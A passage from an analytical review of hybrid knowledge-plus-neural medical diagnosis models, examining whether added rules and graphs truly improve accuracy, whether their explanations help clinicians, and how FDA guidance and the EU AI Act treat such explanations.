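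Wei and colleagues also trained CogInfer on each kind of input separately. With only the graph inputs, its F1 was 71.1 per cent on Muzhi and 75.9 per cent on MDD. With only the rules, it was about 36 per cent on both. Both versions did worse than logistic regression on the plain list of symptoms, which scored 76.9 and 83.3 per cent.

### More knowledge or more capacity

A hybrid model can be more accurate than a plain one simply because it has more parameters. This is a real possibility for KI-DDI, the system described in *Towards knowledge-infused automated disease diagnosis assistant* (Tomar, Tiwari and Saha, 2024). KI-DDI picks one of 90 diseases from a written conversation between a doctor and a patient. Medical students wrote the 1,367 conversations from an existing set of diagnosis cases. The language model SapBERT turns each conversation into a vector. Another network processes a small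 graph of the patient's symptoms and the diseases most strongly linked to them, and the system combines its output with the vector.

KI-DDI identified the disease in 175 of 273 test conversations (64.1 per cent), compared with 168 (61.5 per cent) for SapBERT, the best text model. The researchers counted 622,000 trainable parameters in KI-DDI and 7,000 in SapBERT. With almost 90 times as many parameters, KI-DDI might have identified the disease in seven more conversations even if its graph had been meaningless.

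Tomar and colleagues built their graph by counting how often symptoms and diseases occurred together in their own conversation data, though they call it external knowledge. They don't mention leaving out the test conversations. The text-only baseline also had medical knowledge, because SapBERT had already learned medical synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS).

The doctor's questions affected accuracy far more than the graph did. A model without the graph was right 23.8 per cent of the time when given only the patient's opening complaint, and 59.0 per cent of the time when given the whole conversation.

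PRIME, an older system, illustrates that gains may also be small because the network already has the information in the rules. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Prediction on Electronic Health Records with Prior Medical Knowledge*, used it to predict heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and kidney disease 270 days ahead. A small model estimates the risk from known risk factors, such as age, high blood pressure and its duration. Training penalises the main network for departing from this estimate, and the final prediction adds the two.

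Ma and colleagues tested PRIME with two types of network on all three diseases. The AUC rose in all six comparisons, but only by 0.001 to 0.009. The networks' visit records already included the diagnosis codes for high blood pressure and smoking. For COPD, 86 per cent of patients had no recorded underlying condition on PRIME's list, and for them PRIME sets the risk-factor estimate equal to the network's prediction.

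### Giving a model the wrong knowledge

The direct way to tell whether a gain in accuracy comes from medical knowledge or from extra model capacity is to train the same model with false knowledge. *GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) did this with an early model that uses a hierarchy of diagnosis codes. The model represents each code by a weighted average of its own vector and the vectors of the broader classes above it. Viral pneumonia might be 30 per cent its own vector, 50 per cent pneumonia and 20 per cent lung disease. The model learns these weights in training, so a code with few patients can rely on a broader class with many. A recurrent network, which processes visits in order, then makes the prediction. *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records*, a 2024 survey, lists later models that replace the fixed hierarchy with a graph retrieved for each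 patient.

For the control, Choi and colleagues gave each code five randomly chosen ancestors. They tested how well the models predicted heart failure and the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, using intensive-care records. For the next visit, the table shows how often a diagnosis was among the model's top 20 guesses.

| Test | No hierarchy | Random ancestors | Real ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
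| Heart failure, 10% of training data (AUC) | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.798 |
| Heart failure, all training data (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.845 |
| Next visit, uncommon diagnoses (%) | 7.3 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Next visit, most common diagnoses (%) | 62.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |

GRAM was more accurate with the real hierarchy than with none, and less accurate with a random one, so it was using the medical content. In the table, real ancestors beat random ones by almost 19 points for the most common diagnoses but beat no hierarchy by only 1.2, so most of the 19 points came from the damage done by the false hierarchy. A test therefore needs a version with no knowledge as well as one with false knowledge.

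Choi and colleagues' headline gain of 10 points on uncommon diagnoses came from the GRAM+ version, which reached 17.9 per cent. GRAM+ starts training from vectors that reflect which codes occur together. Choi and colleagues did not test random ancestors with the same starting vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hierarchy. Replacing every code with its parent class, without GRAM's learned shares, reached 13.3 per cent.

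Ten years later, the same kind of control gave a very different result for systems that answer exam questions. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) retrained two such systems, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, which both combine SapBERT with a network that processes a graph built from UMLS. The questions came from MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions that often describe a patient. They used six versions of the graph and an "empty" one containing only two placeholder concepts, serine (an amino acid) and ethanol.

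| System | Accuracy with six real graphs (%) | Accuracy with the empty graph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 37.5 to 38.7 | 37.4 |
| GreaseLM | 37.7 to 39.3 | 36.7 |

QA-GNN scored about the same without medical facts. With randomly chosen concepts as placeholders, it scored 38.0 per cent, in the middle of the range for real graphs. GreaseLM lost only 1.0 to 2.6 points. The published advantage of QA-GNN over SapBERT was 0.8 points, and that of GreaseLM over QA-GNN was 0.5 points. Both are no larger than the differences between versions of the graph.

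Zeng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the step that matches words to graph concepts. In QA-GNN, this step found no concept in 58.8 per cent of the answer options, so no path through the graph could lead to those answers. The control therefore shows that these systems made little use of their graphs, but a graph that reached the answers might still help. DeLong and colleagues found a similar problem in a different task when they shuffled a graph of drug mechanisms.

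### Stronger language models

Many current systems put facts from a graph into a language model's prompt. DR.KNOWS, for example, draws on UMLS to help a language model generate diagnoses, according to *A Survey on Medical Large Language Models* (2024). *MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a hospital's past diagnoses into a graph of disease categories, diseases and findings, and uses a language model to add the features that distinguish similar diseases. For each new patient, it retrieves these features and the records of similar patients. It outperformed other retrieval methods on synthetic cases and on chronic pain records from a Singapore hospital, with several base models, including GPT-4o. But because a language model wrote part of the graph, the gain may come as much from a better-organised prompt as from outside knowledge.

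Elkin, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence on whether the gain shrinks as the base model improves. In *Semantic Clinical Artificial Intelligence vs Native Large Language Model Performance* (*JAMA Network Open*), they tested three of Meta's Llama models on 313 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Their program identifies the medical concepts in a question and uses embeddings, trained on SNOMED CT and other sources, to find related concepts. It then retrieves triples about these concepts and adds them to the prompt as English sentences. The table combines results from the exam's three parts.

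| Model size (parameters) | Correct alone | Correct with triples | Gain (points) | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 138 (44%) | 178 (57%) | 12.8 | 23% |
| 70 billion | 258 (82%) | 274 (88%) | 5.1 | 29% |
| 405 billion | 265 (85%) | 283 (90%) | 5.8 | 38% |

The gain in points fell by more than half between the smallest model and the middle one, then stayed about the same. This is partly because a better model has fewer errors left to correct. The gain as a share of those errors grew with each larger model.

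The published test statistics imply that adding the triples corrected 27 of the largest model's answers but made 9 right answers wrong.

Elkin and colleagues did not test the effect of irrelevant triples, and one of their examples suggests that they should have. In it, a woman needs to urinate often in the days before she flies, and the right answer is behavioural therapy. The smallest model got this wrong alone and right with the triples. But the triples that the article prints for this question include "abnormal vital signs" predisposing to pneumonia and oral contraceptives causing amenorrhoea, neither of which is relevant to anxiety about flying. Another retrieved triple may have helped, or any additional medical text might have changed the answer.

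Zeng and colleagues tested ten newer language models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but only on questions that each model had first answered wrongly, so the test could not show whether the added facts would also spoil right answers. A random new guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. In a small trial on MedQA, in which the models reasoned step by step, half of the 30 results were below 24 per cent. The results for one model ranged from 9.1 to 54.5 per cent, consistent with one and six correct answers out of 11. Zeng and colleagues caution that these figures do not show which kind of evidence most improves overall accuracy. None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether a graph still helps them.

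### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares one system with and without the added medical knowledge on the same patients, and reports how many diagnoses the knowledge corrects and how many it makes wrong. If it corrects 6 diagnoses in every 100 and makes 3 wrong, a study needs about 800 test patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. CogInfer's test sets were smaller, with 71 and 216 patients.

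The baseline needs as much tuning as the hybrid and a similar number of parameters. The rules and graph should come from outside the test data. The models should also be tested on patients from another hospital, where medical knowledge could help most because recording habits and the mix of diseases may differ. The study also needs versions of the hybrid with no medical knowledge and with false medical knowledge.

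| Study | Comparable baseline | Uncertainty | Another hospital | Empty or false knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (CogInfer) | tuned | not reported | no | no |
| Tomar and colleagues (KI-DDI) | far fewer trainable parameters | significance test | no | no |
| Ma and colleagues (PRIME) | same network | average of ten runs | no | no |
| Choi and colleagues (GRAM) | tuned, similar size | not reported | no | yes |
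| Elkin and colleagues | same language model | significance tests | exam questions | no |
| Zeng and colleagues (retrained systems) | same system | spread over three runs | exam questions | yes |

None of the six meets every condition. *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* (Zhang, Idnay and Weng, 2026) identifies the lack of standardised benchmarks as a continuing problem across the field, which makes the separate studies harder to compare.

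### When labelled cases are few

Supporters of hybrid models often argue that rules help most when labelled cases are scarce. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch in which the hybrid starts well ahead and data-driven models catch up as examples accumulate, but they tested only the two extremes, no training on diagnoses and the full training set. Das's reasoner, which was not trained on outcomes, had mixed results against logistic regression.

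Choi and colleagues tested heart failure prediction with different amounts of training data. GRAM's lead in AUC over the network without a hierarchy was 0.017 with 10 per cent of the training data, about 0.027 with 20 or 30 per cent, and 0.013 with all of it. The hierarchy therefore helped about twice as much with 20 or 30 per cent of the data as with the full set, but the gain was smaller again with 10 per cent. Errors in the hierarchy also did more harm when data were scarce. With 10 per cent of the data, random ancestors lowered the AUC by 0.017, as much as the real ones raised it.

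On the next-visit task, GRAM+ improved accuracy most for diagnoses that were uncommon but not among the rarest fifth. For the rarest fifth in a larger set of outpatient records, its top five guesses included the right diagnosis only 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for the network with no hierarchy and 0.4 per cent for GRAM without the special starting vectors. A broader class can supply general information about a disease, but the model still needs some cases of that disease to tell it from others in the class.

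### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

With small tables of symptoms, interpretable models showed little sign of being less accurate. On Wei and colleagues' test sets, logistic regression, whose weights a person can inspect, diagnosed 54 and 180 patients correctly, against 51 and 179 for a neural network with hidden layers. The rule-based diabetes models did about as well as conventional ones. On a different task, predicting drug uses, PoLo's readable paths led to better rankings than embeddings did.

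The accuracy lost by using a simpler model is easier to see with long patient histories. In Ma and colleagues' study, the best conventional neural network beat logistic regression by 0.024 in AUC for heart failure and COPD and by 0.014 for kidney disease. The logistic regression used only how often each code appeared, not the order of visits. It wasn't especially easy to interpret either, because the heart failure records contained more than 4,000 different codes.

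CogInfer beat logistic regression, but it may not avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Wei and colleagues describe it as a white-box model and show, for example, that it gives high weights to breathlessness and chest tightness for asthma. However, the model creates an input for every combination of symptom, relation and disease, whether or not the graph contains that triple. With the 162 relations used for MDD, a patient with five symptoms has 810 inputs for each disease, far more than a doctor could read.

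Training also adjusts the vectors behind these inputs, so their scores reflect the training diagnoses as well as the graph. Without this adjustment, CogInfer's F1 on MDD was 85.0 per cent, still above logistic regression's 83.3. On Muzhi, its F1 fell from 79.7 to 73.0 per cent, below logistic regression's 76.9, so its advantage there depended on the adjustment.

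## What clinicians can do with the explanations

If rules and graphs add only a few points of accuracy, the main reason to use hybrid models is their explanations. Researchers disagree about what doctors should use explanations for, and few experiments have tested whether explanations help doctors make better decisions.

### Three views of what an explanation is for

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can read directly. If an explanation always matched the black box, she reasoned, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong for some people, and the user can't tell which. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In her best-known example, a short list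 of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, are just as sceptical of explanations added afterwards but draw a different conclusion. They would rather have developers validate models thoroughly on many kinds of patients, and point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol based on trials, although its mechanism is only partly understood. One of their examples of how explanations can mislead is the heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a network. If it colours part of a lung, a doctor still can't tell whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the outline of the heart or something irrelevant. People tend to assume the reason is the one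 they would have given themselves, and so trust the prediction more than they should. The paper does see a use for explanations in development, when engineers look for faults across many cases.

Hybrid-model researchers are more hopeful. In their white paper, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe symbolic rules as a way for experts to look inside a network, check whether its high accuracy has a sound medical basis, and intervene by changing the rules. They would also like systems to show doctors whether the knowledge behind each explanation is well established or based on weak or indirect evidence. Some of their example systems reason with rules directly, but others, such as Doctor XAI, fit rules to an already trained network, and Rudin's objection applies fully to these.

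Validation can show that a model is right for 90 per cent of patients, but not which patients it gets wrong. Explanations would be useful at the bedside if they helped doctors identify those patients. An experiment can test this only if some of the predictions doctors see are wrong.

### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the nine cases came with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely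 in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps of the chest X-rays along with the predictions, and the other 231 to see only the predictions.

Participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time without a model. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
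| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with heat maps, participants did worse than with no model.

The result is strong evidence against heat maps but weaker evidence against rules. A heat map can only highlight parts of a picture, so it can't express "aged 80 or over". A rule could state the bias, as in "if the patient is 80 or older, suggest pneumonia", and most doctors would object to it. But this works only if the model follows the printed rule. A program that printed a textbook pneumonia rule next to the same biased prediction might hide the bias even better than a heat map does. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concluded that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation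 tools.

Other experiments also tested explanations that were not rules. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided and 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction. Also showing them a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised it only slightly, to 88.5 per cent.

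Written reasoning may be more useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three forms of language-model advice. Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only its answer. However, a language model's written reasoning may not be how it reached the answer.

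The choice of cases can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a test, anything that makes people trust the advice will raise their scores.

### Paths that explain drug candidates

Graph paths are closer to rules than heat maps are. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) showed such paths to experts judging possible new uses for drugs, so their results do not cover diagnosis. Their model, TxGNN, is a neural network that computes vectors from a medical knowledge graph and ranks 7,957 drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases. Its Explainer component scores each link in the graph from 0 to 1 for how much the prediction depends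 on it, and the user sees paths made of high-scoring links. One path connects depression to an associated gene, HTR7, and HTR7 to clozapine, a drug that targets it.

Huang and colleagues checked the Explainer by removing links and measuring TxGNN's area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cutoffs. Keeping only the links that scored above 0.5, about 15 per cent of the total, lowered it only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886. Keeping only the other 85 per cent lowered it to 0.628. This is good evidence that the model relies on the high-scoring links as a group, but weaker evidence about any single path, because the network combines many links at once and the user reads them one path at a time.

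Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, of which 12 were correct. They saw some with paths and some without.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |

In a small pilot study, the paths raised experts' accuracy by 25 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.044). But 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so an expert who agreed with every one would have scored 75 per cent. Experts with paths scored only slightly above that, and without paths they scored far below it, probably because they rejected many correct predictions. In the questionnaire, 8 of the 12 participants said they would not rely on predictions without explanations.

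The paths may therefore have helped mainly by making the experts more willing to agree. Suppose an expert accepts 60 per cent of predictions at random. If 12 of the 16 predictions are correct, this expert is right 55 per cent of the time. If the paths raise acceptance to 95 per cent, accuracy rises to 72.5 per cent with no improvement in judgement. If only 4 of the 16 predictions were correct, the same change would lower accuracy from 45 to 27.5 per cent. To tell better judgement from greater willingness to agree, a study has to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and it needs more than four incorrect ones.

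One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how experts can persuade themselves that a path supports a prediction. TxGNN's top candidate for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and weakens muscles, was the sleeping pill zolpidem, which seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. The Explainer's path went through GABRG2, a gene linked to autism, whose protein zolpidem acts on. The researchers then found reports that zolpidem can temporarily rouse some patients with severe brain injuries, and they took this as support. They may be right, but the links record only that the drug acts on the protein and that the gene is linked to autism, not whether the drug's action would help or harm. An expert who expected harm could have read the same path as a warning.

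### Rules that a radiologist can edit

The white paper's clearest example of experts intervening is a 2024 system for chest X-rays by Ngan and colleagues. It starts with a trained image network built from kernels, small filters that each respond to a visual pattern. A program called ERIC extracts compact rules about which kernels are active when the network makes a given diagnosis. A clustering method groups the kernels and matches the groups to medical concepts, using the image regions that activate them most. Clinicians review the rules on screen and can edit them to keep only medically meaningful concepts. The system then uses the edited rules to train the network further.

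Suppose one rule is "if the diaphragm is obscured and a drainage tube is visible, there is fluid around the lung". A radiologist would see the problem, because doctors insert the tube after they have found the fluid. The network has learned to recognise treated patients and may miss untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most. Deleting the tube condition and retraining could correct this for every future patient, not only for one whose doctor notices the mistake.

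According to Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues, the work showed that groups of kernels carry conceptual information the network needs to perform well, but that a kernel's heat map may not highlight a medically relevant region unless experts deliberately define the regions. The names in the rules therefore depend on human labelling, and a rule that mentions the diaphragm may be about something near it. Retraining also produces a new network, so somebody has to extract the rules again to check whether the edit worked.

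Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe what the experts learned about the network but do not report whether the edited model, or the doctors using it, diagnosed patients better. Even so, this may be the most promising use of rules, because the expert works without time pressure, sees the model's general behaviour and can test a change before it affects any patient. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept it too, since it amounts to looking for faults during development. The main obstacle is that a clinician with little machine-learning background can't reasonably be expected to build, tune or maintain such a system. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues concede this and call for simpler tools.

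### A language model as narrator

Some developers keep the numbers and have a language model turn them into prose. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, did this for a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. They started with 18 measurements from MIMIC-IV, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, then added an embedding of each patient's SNOMED CT codes and counts of the broader categories the codes belong to. They trained four kinds of model with and without these additions. The AUC was 0.71–0.74 without them and 0.74–0.77 with them.

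All four models improved significantly, but the source of the gain is uncertain. The models without SNOMED did not receive the patients' codes at all, so a plain list of codes might have helped as much as the ontology. If the codes came from billing records, which hospitals complete after discharge, some may also describe complications that a doctor could not have known about on the first day. A higher AUC also did not always help to identify patients at risk. The AUC of the best model, XGBoost, rose from 0.73 to 0.77, but at its cutoff the model flagged 18 per cent of the patients who died, down from 20 per cent.

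The explanations start from SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. If the average risk is 15 per cent and a patient's is 40 per cent, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 25 percentage points to high blood urea, 8 to low urine output and 5 to low oxygen. NEURON passes these scores to a language model, together with the patient's notes, the SNOMED categories and a table of clinical thresholds. The prompt excludes any mention of SHAP or the system's internal mechanics, and the resulting explanation reads like a doctor's summary.

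Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that these narratives scored 0.807 on "human-aligned" measures, against 0.558 for SHAP's output written as text. No humans gave the scores. A second language model rated the explanations on four qualities, and the overall score is the average:

| Quality rated | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
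| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narratives were easier to follow but hardly more faithful. The judge rated faithfulness by whether the text reflected the inputs it was given without inventing causes, and did not check it against the prediction model. The averages come from 30 drafts generated from the same patient's data, so the spread around them reflects differences between drafts, not between patients.

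By another measure, the narratives cover 94 per cent of the features that mattered most to the prediction, but the calculation leaves out the SNOMED embedding, which is part of what makes the system a hybrid. Chandrasekaran and colleagues merge the embedding's 32 numbers into a single factor because none of them has a clinical meaning. They accept that the embedding improves accuracy but not clarity.

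Fluent text can also mislead in ways that a bar chart would not. A smaller language model wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when neither was in the data. The larger model chosen instead was more reliable but still added outside information. The example narrative ends with "actionable themes", such as better respiratory support, but a feature that predicts death does not necessarily cause it. Of the patients who died, 41 per cent had received norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, compared with 20 per cent of survivors. Doctors give it to the sickest patients, so withholding it to lower the predicted risk would endanger them.

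Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to survey clinicians next, which would improve on a language model's ratings but would still measure opinions. In the imaging review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but the same general kind of explanation failed to protect participants from Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues report that experts also gave favourable ratings to REx, a system that finds explanatory paths for drug repurposing. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, researchers followed the gaze of intensive-care physicians treating simulated sepsis patients. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Their reports of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they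 looked at them.

Of these experiments, only TxGNN's measured how experts' decisions changed when they saw something like a medical rule, and those decisions were about drug candidates. The others tested heat maps or generated text, except the X-ray experiment, which tested rules but did not measure doctors' diagnoses.

### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, the explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information that doctors ordinarily use, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must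 also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A product that fails a criterion becomes a medical device, which FDA can oversee, but it is not banned. The X-ray system fails the first criterion however good its rules are. A program that ranks Alice's possible diagnoses from her symptoms and test results could pass all four, and the quality of its explanation matters a great deal.

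For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose what information the software uses, how the algorithm works in general, what data the developers used, and how the software performed in clinical studies. FDA also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including missing ones, and notes that professionals understand a recommendation better when they can see how the logic applied to that patient. This combines the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want with the inspection that hybrid-model researchers want. Medmarc, an insurer, notes that FDA expected a detailed description of the algorithm's logic in the 2022 version but now accepts the developer's "general approach". At a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that software built on a large language model may qualify if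 it sufficiently enables independent review.

FDA also considers whether clinicians have time to review the software's reasons. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, and holds that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have that time. In Huang and colleagues' study, the experts took three times as long when they had paths to read. An explanation that doctors have no time to read would not satisfy the criterion, even if it were perfectly faithful.

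### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Software is not exempt for being easy to review. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the result.

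These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, lists medical devices in the second group. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to a European Parliament summary. It does not cover some other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms therefore already has to make clear that it is a machine.

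### Would a readable but unfaithful rule be enough?

A program might print Alice's shorter rule beside a TransE ranking that never used the rule. Its manufacturer could argue that the program satisfies FDA because the doctor can check that Alice has a fever and that fever indicates flu, and then accept or reject the suggestion on medical grounds. On this reading, the "basis" of a recommendation is the medical evidence for it, regardless of how the software arrived at it.

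FDA's examples point to a stricter reading. One describes software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor cannot learn which key variables influenced the recommendation. The doctor cannot learn this from the rule printed for Alice either, and the rule makes the omission hard to notice.

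Enforcing the stricter reading would be difficult. FDA may ask for usability tests if it doubts that professionals can review the basis, but officials at the March briefing had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. A usability test would probably miss an unfaithful rule because it tests the doctors, not the software. One way to test the software is to delete Alice's fever from her record and see whether the ranking changes.

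Article 13 of the AI Act leads to a similar conclusion. A doctor who takes the printed rule for the program's reasoning has misinterpreted the output, so a system that encourages this mistake is hard to call transparent. The Act does not define how closely an explanation must match a model, though the technical standards now in preparation could. Existing products may be exempt even from those. Cuatrecasas explains that if a provider lawfully sells a system before the new obligations apply to it, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A diagnostic program with unfaithful rules that goes on sale before August 2028 could therefore remain on sale afterwards, subject only to the existing law on medical devices.
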